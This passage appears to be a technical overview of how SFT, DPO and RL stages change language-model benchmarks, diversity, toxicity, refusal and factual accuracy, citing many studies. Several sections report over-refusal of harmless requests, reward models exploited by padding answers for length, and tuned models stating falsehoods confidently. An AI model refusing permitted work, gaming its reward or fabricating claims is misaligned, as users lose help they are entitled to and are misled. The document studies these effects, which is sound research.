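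| Test | 8B: after SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: RL | 70B: after SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | +2.8 | −0.5 | 78.9 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 29.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 48.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 46.8 | +9.3 | −1.1 | 55.7 | +12.2 | −0.3 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 82.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
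| DROP (questions about a passage) | 61.3 | +1.2 | +0.1 | 77.2 | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | +10.5 | +1.7 | 53.7 | +8.6 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | +8.1 | +3.3 | 91.1 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 81.4 | −2.8 | +0.6 | 87.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | +8.3 | +1.3 | 82.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 | +21.1 | +1.0 | 26.3 | +23.3 | +0.2 |

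AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. DPO raised this win rate by more than 20 points at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it raised instruction following by only half a point, and accuracy rose on some tests and fell on others. Lambert and colleagues' overall average covers 12 tests, including safety. The win rate alone accounts for 43% of the average's net rise under DPO at 8 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion.

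Still, DPO improved more than style. It raised scores on MATH, where a program marks the answers, by 8.6 and 10.5 points. The preference data included mathematics prompts, so the model had been trained on this type of task. The data also included about 107,000 prompts that SFT had not used and some responses from other models, so some of the gain may come from new material rather than from learning by comparison.

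The table has no scores for the base models, so it doesn't show the effect of SFT. GSM8K allows a rough estimate. With eight worked examples, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% in a test by An and colleagues, and Tülu 3's SFT version scored 76.2%. SFT therefore seems to have added about 20 points, although the two teams may have marked answers differently. The SFT data included about 50,000 synthetic problems like those in GSM8K.

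RL with verifiable rewards mostly improved the skills it trained. At 8 billion parameters, its largest gains were on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. At 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and the RL stage then raised it to 67.3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open model family, also found gains from the RL stage at two model sizes.

### Tests kept out of development

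Lambert and colleagues chose their data and methods using all the tests in the table, so the recipe could have become fitted to those tests. They therefore built a second suite and did not look at its scores during development. It uses different tests to cover the same skills, except safety. For example, it has harder exam questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and DeepMind Mathematics in place of GSM8K and MATH.

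Instruction following most needed a second test because Lambert and colleagues had generated training instructions for all 25 types of constraint in IFEval, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A higher IFEval score therefore shows that the model handles familiar constraints better. The second suite includes IFEval-OOD, which tests constraints outside those 25 types.

Another test, IFBench, adds 58 constraints that IFEval lacks, and models often do much worse on it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench for their largest reasoning model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5% and 37.3%. IFBench may simply be harder, but a team that reports only IFEval will probably overstate how well its model follows new instructions.

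The test prompt can also change the apparent effect of a training stage. While designing the second suite, Lambert and colleagues tried two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics on older models, including SFT and DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B made with their previous recipe, Tülu 2. With worked examples in a style meant for base models, the SFT version scored 21.7% and the DPO version 18.6%. With a prompt that explained the task and the answer format, they scored 13.6% and 14.5%. DPO appears to lower the score with the first prompt and raise it slightly with the second, so a team should test each checkpoint with more than one prompt.

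### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measures whether a gain shrinks as test inputs become less like the training data, which a set of benchmarks doesn't show. The experiment used versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained for two tasks.

For summarisation, the researchers trained models on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model on about 64,000 comparisons. They tested the models on other Reddit posts and then on news articles. For instruction following, they used existing models trained on machine-generated requests. They tested these models on new requests generated the same way, then on AlpacaEval, which draws on several public datasets, and finally on requests with linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining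 each choice.

These tests measure transfer to new kinds of input. None of them is an unseen task in FLAN's sense, because summarising a news article is still summarisation.

Kirk and colleagues compared the SFT model alone, the same model trained further with RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 doesn't change the model's parameters, so any gain from it comes from the reward model's choices. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer.

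| Test inputs | Order of win rates | Fall in win rate from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Machine-generated requests (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | – |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Requests with linked steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

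RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but that doesn't always mean it generalised better. Most of its lead on news articles was already present on Reddit posts. It clearly generalised better than SFT only on requests with linked steps, the largest shift in instruction following. In direct comparisons with SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 each scored about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar requests, which is a small sign of the same effect.

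The summarisation result also depends on how well the reward model transfers. The reward model predicted people's choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where people agree with each other less often. Best-of-16 could therefore still select good news summaries, but none better than the best of the 16 the SFT model wrote. It also takes more compute each time someone uses the model.

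The news result has little support from human raters. In general, GPT-4 agreed with human choices about as often as people agreed with each other. But when Kirk and colleagues had two people check summaries of 25 news articles, they gave the RLHF and SFT models the same win rate against the reference summaries, 30%. GPT-4 gave the RLHF model 24% and the SFT model 8%. A sample of 25 is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong, but the human ratings don't confirm that people prefer the RLHF model's news summaries.

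### What the theory proves

Kirk and colleagues mention two possible reasons why RLHF transfers better, but tested neither. RLHF trains a model on its own outputs, so the model may learn to handle situations that the demonstrations don't cover. SFT may also be more likely than RLHF to teach a model to state things that conflict with what it learned in pretraining.

A mathematical result from 2026 addresses a narrower question. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, limit how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one on new prompts. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty, averaged over all prompts. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent on $n$ training prompts, they prove that, with high probability,

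$$J(\pi_{\theta^*}) - J(\pi_{\theta_S}) \le \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\big(T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters, $\theta_S$ is the set that training found, and $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts halve the second term. Halving the first takes 16 times as many steps. If each step uses only a sample of the prompts, as in practice, the first term becomes $T^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

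The proof needs strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and training must use the true reward, which the reward model in ordinary RLHF only estimates. As the number of training prompts grows, their features must also cover nearly everything that a new prompt could contain. Under a stronger version of this condition, training on enough prompts can reach only the true parameters, but Li and colleagues accept that real prompts are usually too limited to meet this condition.

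The theorem also requires the new prompts to come from the same source as the training prompts. It therefore helps explain why RLHF on Reddit posts works on other Reddit posts, but it doesn't cover transfer to news articles or a reward model that gives higher scores to longer outputs even when they are no better.

### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made outputs more alike. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from each model and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, but the difference was much smaller across different posts. Best-of-16 summaries varied about as much as the SFT model's across posts, or more, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the loss of variety.

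A third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference between the methods. Early tests on the instruction-following models also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts. SFT can affect variety too. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

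Variety is useful only if the outputs are good enough to use. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that pass a quality check. The simplest version of their measure is

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of valid outputs with distinct meanings}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

The tests used 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 creative writing prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if their results matched on all of those inputs. A judge model rated the creative writing for quality and similarity.

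Suppose an SFT model writes 100 programs, of which 40 run, and 30 of those behave differently from one another. A preference-trained model also writes 100, of which 80 run and 48 of those are distinct in the same sense. The distinct share of the programs that run falls from 75% to 60%, but effective diversity, the share of all 100 programs that both run and are distinct, rises from 0.30 to 0.48.

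Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Preference-trained models wrote valid programs that were more alike than those from SFT models, but they wrote so many more of them that they produced more distinct valid programs in total. They also had higher effective diversity in creative writing. A team generating ideas or synthetic data should therefore count distinct usable outputs per 100 attempts. If the team can easily discard bad outputs and needs the widest range among the rest, the SFT model may still be worth testing.

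### Preference training in recent pipelines

Developers now often combine preference training with much more RL with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the same three steps as Tülu 3, which are SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning version improved after each step. They also credit DPO with teaching the model to solve problems that SFT alone could not, and with preparing it for RL. A longer RL run improved the 32-billion-parameter model further.

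The team trained even its base model on instruction data and written-out reasoning late in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if such data contains test questions, RL can seem to work even when the reward is meaningless. For a separate set of models that go straight from pretraining to RL, they removed any RL training data that overlapped with the pretraining data.

*Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon, uses preference training only at the end. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, start from the 106-billion-parameter base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, and run SFT on 9 million examples. The seven stages after SFT all use reinforcement learning:

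| Stage after SFT | What decides the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | GPQA (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests run on the code | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Coding agent | Tests run on the code | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
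| Search agent | A judge model | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and this order limits how long the model trains on it. This stage handles open-ended requests, where no program can check quality. It raised both win rates but barely changed the other scores the team monitored. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, while results on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed level for 2025 and fell by 1.25 points for 2024.

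The IFBench scores show most clearly where instruction following improved. The SFT model scored 57.8%, 24 points above GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model that the base model's developer had trained from the same base. The instruction-following stage then added 14 points, and RLHF added less than one. By the RLHF stage, the model had little left to learn from a general reward model about following instructions exactly.

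Small differences in these results mean little. The final model scored 80.7% on IFBench in the RLHF stage's own evaluation and 76.9% in the main results, and two runs of AIME 2025 on the same SFT model differed by 4.6 points. Chang and colleagues also didn't run any one set of tests at every stage. For example, the model's creative-writing score was 38.6% before RLHF and 53.0% after it, compared with 60.3% for GLM-4.5-Air. Without a score for the SFT model, it's unclear whether the stages between SFT and RLHF had lowered the model's score.

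### Data, method and the KL penalty

A poor match between the prompts and the reward model can undo gains from earlier stages. Chang and colleagues tried several prompt sets for RLHF, with an existing open reward model providing the scores:

- Prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, noticeably harmed coding and instruction following until the team removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise broken responses.
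- HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, had tasks that the reward model could not score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks were unsuitable because the reward model could not tell whether a response had met the requirements.

The final run used the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, even though HelpSteer3 had more variety. A team can avoid some of these failures by first checking whether the reward model correctly ranks responses of known quality for each type of prompt, then leaving out the types where the reward model does little better than chance.

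The choice between DPO and PPO matters partly because it affects whose responses the model learns from. Lambert and colleagues used a length-adjusted form of DPO because it was simpler and took fewer resources than investigating PPO. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that DPO produces a better model. They narrowed the main difference between the methods by including responses from their own SFT model in the preference data. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because the reward then applies to what the model writes during training. They used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of separately estimating the expected reward, as PPO does.

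Comparisons of finished models are a weak guide to choosing between DPO and RL methods such as PPO. Shypula and colleagues group models as SFT, DPO or RL, but the RL group includes Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on different data from the DPO model it is compared with. It also includes the final Tülu 3, which was trained with DPO before RL on verifiable rewards. A fair test would start DPO and PPO from the same SFT model, use the same prompts and preference data, and tune each method's settings separately. If a team can't run that test, DPO on fresh responses from its own model is a sensible first attempt. PPO or GRPO makes more sense when the team has a reward model tested on its own prompts.

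Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients ($\beta$) from 0.01 to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs vary more, so they tested whether raising it would trade some quality for variety. Higher values generally lowered both. This was one model on one task, but it means a team can't assume a larger $\beta$ will restore variety.

Other settings also affect how far the model moves from its starting point. In Tülu 3's RL stage, a higher learning rate could make the KL divergence jump early in training and lower the average score. Chang and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reasoning stage, where programs check the answers. Removing the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit.

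### Longer answers that win comparisons

People often choose the longer of two answers. In the three preference datasets that Chang and colleagues considered, the average lengths in tokens were:

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | +69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | +18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | +8% |

A longer answer can be better because it is more complete, so these figures don't prove that people are biased toward length. But a reward model trained on such pairs can lower its loss by rewarding length itself, and RLHF can greatly amplify even a mild preference for longer answers.

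Suppose labellers compare answer A, the simple account of the moon landing, with a copy that adds two paragraphs of friendly padding, and choose the padded copy 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model under the RLHF objective has odds of giving the padded answer over the plain one that are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times those of the reference model. A model that always padded would win 60% of comparisons against one that never did, even though both gave the same facts.

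Developers try to prevent this. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted response lengths in their DPO data to encourage short answers in the chat version of Olmo 3. Chang and colleagues found that answers had grown longer over earlier training stages without becoming much more useful, so they reduced the RLHF reward for overlong responses.

RLHF raised Rufus-Air's win rates sharply, while its mathematics scores stayed flat. The flat scores don't necessarily mean the higher win rates were a false gain, because the stage trained the model on general conversation and there was little reason to expect mathematics to improve. The length penalty also makes padded answers a less likely explanation for the higher win rates. Padding is an even less likely explanation for Tülu 3's gains, because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and accuracy on MATH also rose.

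To check for a false gain, a team can run the SFT and preference-trained models on the same new prompts and calculate the win rate twice, once for all pairs of answers and once for pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. If the preference-trained model wins 65% of all pairs but only 50% of those of similar length, the gain probably comes from length. The team should also grade both sets of answers for accuracy.

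## Which harmful and false outputs each stage reduces

A model that wins more comparisons can still write abusive text, help with a burglary or invent facts. SFT and preference training affect these outputs differently, and the effects depend heavily on what the training data contains.

### Toxic text

Base models do badly on toxicity tests that ask them to continue a toxic passage, because toxic text on the web is often followed by more toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to mirror a toxic prompt, and that the instruction-tuned releases did so much less. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found a similar fall in all four Llama and Gemma models it examined. Both papers compared base models with finished ones, so they can't show which stage reduced the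 toxicity.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also tested the intermediate checkpoints. These are the checkpoints' scores on PolyTox, a multilingual toxicity test where lower is better. Apertus is an open family of multilingual models from Switzerland.

| Model | Base | After the developer's SFT | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 45.9 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
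| Apertus 8B | 45.9 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 7.9 | 12.1 | 7.8 |

SFT produced 84% of the total fall in the score for Olmo 3 and 92% for Apertus 8B. For Apertus v1.5, SFT raised the score and the later stages lowered it again. Its base model already refused about 30% of the harmless prompts in another test, which suggests that its pretraining text included assistant-style refusals.

SFT doesn't necessarily lower toxicity. *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) compared six instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found no difference in toxicity on average, though it measured only explicit profanity. A model tuned on uncensored ChatGPT conversations was more toxic than one tuned on a filtered version of them. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO, but the changes were not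 significant.

The choice of data also mattered when Neuwinger and colleagues trained the Apertus 8B base model themselves. SFT on general instructions mixed with safety examples cut the PolyTox score from 45.9 to 14.4, and DPO then cut it to 7.1. SFT on the safety examples alone cut the score to 3.2, but the resulting model met only 46.8% of the checkable instructions in IFEval, compared with 67.8% for the model trained on the mixture.

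Preference training can also reduce toxicity without an SFT stage before it. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO directly to six existing models, using 24,576 pairs of English continuations in which the preferred one was not toxic. They then tested the models in 17 languages:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
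|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The toxicity columns give the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so the figures are much higher than the share of continuations that are toxic. If each continuation independently had a 2.5% chance of being toxic, about 47% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

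Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a separate language model, rose for all six models. A rise usually means less fluent writing. Wording also became less varied in the Llama and Aya models. A higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made the writing less fluent. BLOOM 7.1B scored about the same before and after DPO on exam questions and other ability tests in four languages.

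The two smallest models improved most, probably because Li and colleagues trained all of their parameters but less than 2% of the parameters in the others. For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations, so a team can use that test to predict where English data will be enough. The experiment didn't include a model trained by SFT on the non-toxic continuations alone, so it doesn't show that the comparisons were necessary.

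### Why instruction tuning can increase harmful help

A base model may fail to help with a crime only because it doesn't answer requests reliably, as with GPT-3 and the shoplifting question. Instruction tuning removes this accidental protection. If every demonstration does what the user asked, the model isn't trained to treat a request for a burglary guide differently from any other request.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They judged 44 of its 50 responses to malicious instructions unsafe. Yet the model usually answered safely when asked for its opinion. It would disagree with a prejudiced claim, but write an argument for the same claim if told to. A safety test made up of opinion questions would therefore miss most of this unsafe behaviour.

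The team then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the same 20,000 instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals, and the team checked them by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

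Training on safety examples phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", protected against malicious instructions better than training on examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?" Safety data should therefore include both forms.

Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, which contains safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were dangerous. The researchers suspect that the data had too few harmless requests with alarming words. If so, adding such requests with normal answers would be a better remedy than just cutting the number of refusals. The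 researchers did not test deliberate attempts to get round the refusals, so 500 safety examples may be too few for a public product.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same conflict in preference training. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, without a separate SFT stage on human demonstrations. In some conversations, crowd workers asked the models for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which training then treated as the worse one.

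Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense because a detailed plan for a bank robbery is a more helpful response than a refusal, but also a more harmful one. Reward models trained on both kinds learned to score each well, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportion of each in the training data.

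The language models were harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that the models had been trained too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness by recognising harmful requests and refusing them, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The workers had also picked only the more harmful response, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like.

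Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also proposed asking workers for the best possible response, such as one that explains why a request is harmful. OpenAI later changed the reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). An SFT stage first teaches the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe outputs by severity and rewards helpfulness in outputs that comply with the safety policy, so a partial but safe answer can score higher than a flat refusal.

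Anthropic's RLHF training lowered the average zero-shot accuracy of small models on seven standard tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, but raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The large models' few-shot accuracy stayed about the same. They did worse only on TriviaQA.

Size alone doesn't prevent an alignment tax, since InstructGPT had one at 175 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues collected their feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the data more suitable for large models. The format of their multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The losses a team measures on a small model will probably change when it uses the same recipe on a larger one.

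### Harmful and harmless requests together

A model that refuses everything never helps with a crime. It would score 100% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only about 44% on the full XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports both scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Test (higher is better) | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards |
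|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

After SFT, the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests. DPO lowered that refusal rate by four points but made the model slightly better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Ettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern on XSTest for the chat version of Olmo 3, which scored 91.3 after SFT, 93.1 after DPO and 93.2 at the end of training. The reasoning version scored 91.6 after both SFT and DPO, and 90.9 at the end.

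Neuwinger and colleagues found much larger changes with a multilingual test. They removed the harmful words from each request, translated the remaining template, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. A request for help stealing a car, for example, might become a request for help insuring one. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models answered and of harmless requests that they refused:

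| Model | Stage | Harmful, answered (not English) | Harmless, refused (English) | Harmless, refused (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | 5.6 | 45.5 | 12.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Final | 15.1 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Apertus 8B | SFT | 11.0 | 24.6 | 12.6 |
| Apertus 8B | Final | 10.5 | 34.1 | 12.5 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | SFT | 5.7 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Final | 2.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |

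After SFT, Olmo 3 refused nearly half of the harmless English requests. The later stages fixed most of that, but the model then answered almost three times as many harmful requests in other languages. Apertus v1.5 instead refused more requests of every kind after the later stages. The stages after SFT therefore don't have a fixed effect on safety. A change in either the refusal rate for harmless requests or the answer rate for harmful ones, taken alone, may just mean the model has become more or less willing to answer in general.

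The refusal figures for harmless requests are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The SFT row for Apertus v1.5 is also less reliable, because the judge model could not score 10% to 35% of the replies.

The final Olmo 3 model answered only 2.2% of the harmful requests in English, so an English-only test would have missed its main weakness, which was answering harmful requests in other languages. The larger Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of HarmBench's original English requests but 13.7% of the translated versions. Learning to refuse in English may therefore carry over to other languages less reliably than learning to avoid toxic text does.

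Neuwinger and colleagues trained the finished Apertus 8B further, first with SFT on their safety mixture and then with DPO. SFT cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 10.5% to 2.3%, but raised the share of harmless non-English requests it refused from 12.5% to 14.2%. DPO then reduced harmful answers to 0.5% and refusals of harmless non-English requests to 8.0%.

The DPO data helps explain this. The pairs came from the newly tuned model's own responses, and because it almost never complied with harmful requests, most of those requests produced no pair. So 91% of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless requests, and DPO mostly trained the model to stop refusing them. On OR-Bench, another set of supposedly harmless prompts, however, DPO raised refusals from 27.4% to 34.6%, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of those prompts deserve a refusal. SFT had also lowered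 the model's GSM8K score from 63.3% to 50.3%, and DPO recovered only about one point.

DPO may fail to teach refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three unsuccessful attempts. In one, training accuracy was nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The DPO margin compares two complete responses, but the first few tokens the model generates determine whether it starts to refuse or comply. If the model is still most likely to start by complying, the margin can be large while users see no change. Teams should therefore generate responses at every checkpoint and count the refusals.

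Reinforcement learning can also make a model comply with fewer harmless requests, even when the training data includes such requests. Reflection, an AI company, trained its Beam model on harmful, borderline and harmless prompts together. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model during this stage, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next stage lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. After both stages, the model refused harmful requests somewhat more often than the SFT model and answered harmless ones almost as often, so measuring only the RL stage would have greatly overstated the loss of compliance.

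### False claims

InstructGPT's SFT stage reduced fabrication in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. But when a model has to answer from memory, SFT can add false claims.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first studied this with biographies, which they could check against Wikipedia. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a response into short factual claims and gives the percentage that are correct. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The base model wrote some of the training biographies from memory and others with access to retrieved documents.

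| Llama 2 7B | Claims correct | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO preferring its own more accurate biographies | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5% | 34.9 |

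Training on the biographies written with documents gave the least accurate models, even though those biographies were the most accurate. The biographies probably contained facts the base model didn't know, so it learned to write in similar detail without knowing enough to do so accurately, as the model tuned on LIMA's long answers had. DPO made this far worse, because it rewarded the detailed biographies over the ones that kept to facts the model knew.

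Lin and colleagues then tested ordinary assistant training on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. SFT used 3,200 human-written responses, and DPO used pairs that the SFT model had written and scored for how well they followed instructions. They compared this with their own method, FLAME:

| Llama 2 70B | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, few-shot | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
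| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Standard SFT added 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 false ones per biography. DPO, with a reward that favoured detailed answers, added another 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones, and made the biographies about 22% longer. At each stage, only about 30% of the net increase in claims was correct.

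The share of claims that are correct and the number of false claims per answer can both rise. On a set of general factual questions, DPO raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6% and the number of false claims per answer from 29.0 to 34.6, so both measures are worth reporting.

FLAME changes what the model trains on at each stage:

1. A model sorts the instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't.
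2. In SFT, human responses remain for requests such as stories. For factual requests, the base model writes the responses itself, guided by five examples, so that they contain little it doesn't know.
3. In DPO, the usual pairs remain, and factual requests get extra ones. A checker with access to documents scores several of the model's responses, and the most accurate becomes the preferred response and the least accurate the rejected one.
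4. The method discards an extra pair if its two responses differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

Replacing only the SFT stage raised the final share of correct claims from 42.3% to 46.3%. Replacing only the DPO stage raised it to 44.9%, and replacing both raised it to 47.9%, so SFT was the more useful stage to change. The full method won 51.2% of comparisons with standard training, so it did not reduce helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues trained with DPO on factual pairs alone, accuracy also improved, but the win rate fell to 40.8%. Even with the full method, the tuned model made more than twice as many false claims per biography as the base model, because it wrote much more.

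Training can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned releases 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. The count rose from 38 in the base model to 596 in the tuned release for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 97 to 1,366 for Mistral 7B. About 68% of the confident errors recurred when the researchers sampled ten new answers, so asking again is a poor way to catch them.

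Huang and colleagues attribute most of this increase to changes in the models' parameters, but their control experiment only partly supports this. When they repeated the test with the base models' plain prompts instead of the chat format, about half of Mistral 7B's increase remained, compared with a third of Qwen3-8B's and 15% of Llama 3 8B's. Much of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from the chat format, at least in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. Part of the remainder may come from DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the margin between two responses grows, even if nothing the model has learned supports the difference. When the researchers limited the margin, Mistral 7B's confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

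Reasoning training is another source of false claims. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and found that false answers were much more common after large-scale reinforcement learning or SFT on long chains of reasoning.

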